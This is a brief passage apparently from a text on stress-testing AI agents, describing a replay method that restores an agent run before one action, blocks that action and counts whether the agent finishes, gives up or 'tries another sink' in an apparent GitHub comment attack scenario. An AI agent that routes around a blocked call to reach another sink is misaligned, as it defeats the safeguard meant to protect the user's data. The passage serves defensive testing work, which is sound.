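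A tester can study these reactions without starting every run from the beginning. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method for diagnosing agents' failures that restores the exact state before one action, replaces that action and lets the original agent continue, then compares the result with a placebo run. Similarly, the tester could restore the GitHub run to the moment before the comment, refuse the call and let the agent continue. Over many repeats, the tester would count how often the agent finishes its task, gives up or tries another sink. This requires an environment that can be restored exactly, such as a simulated repository.
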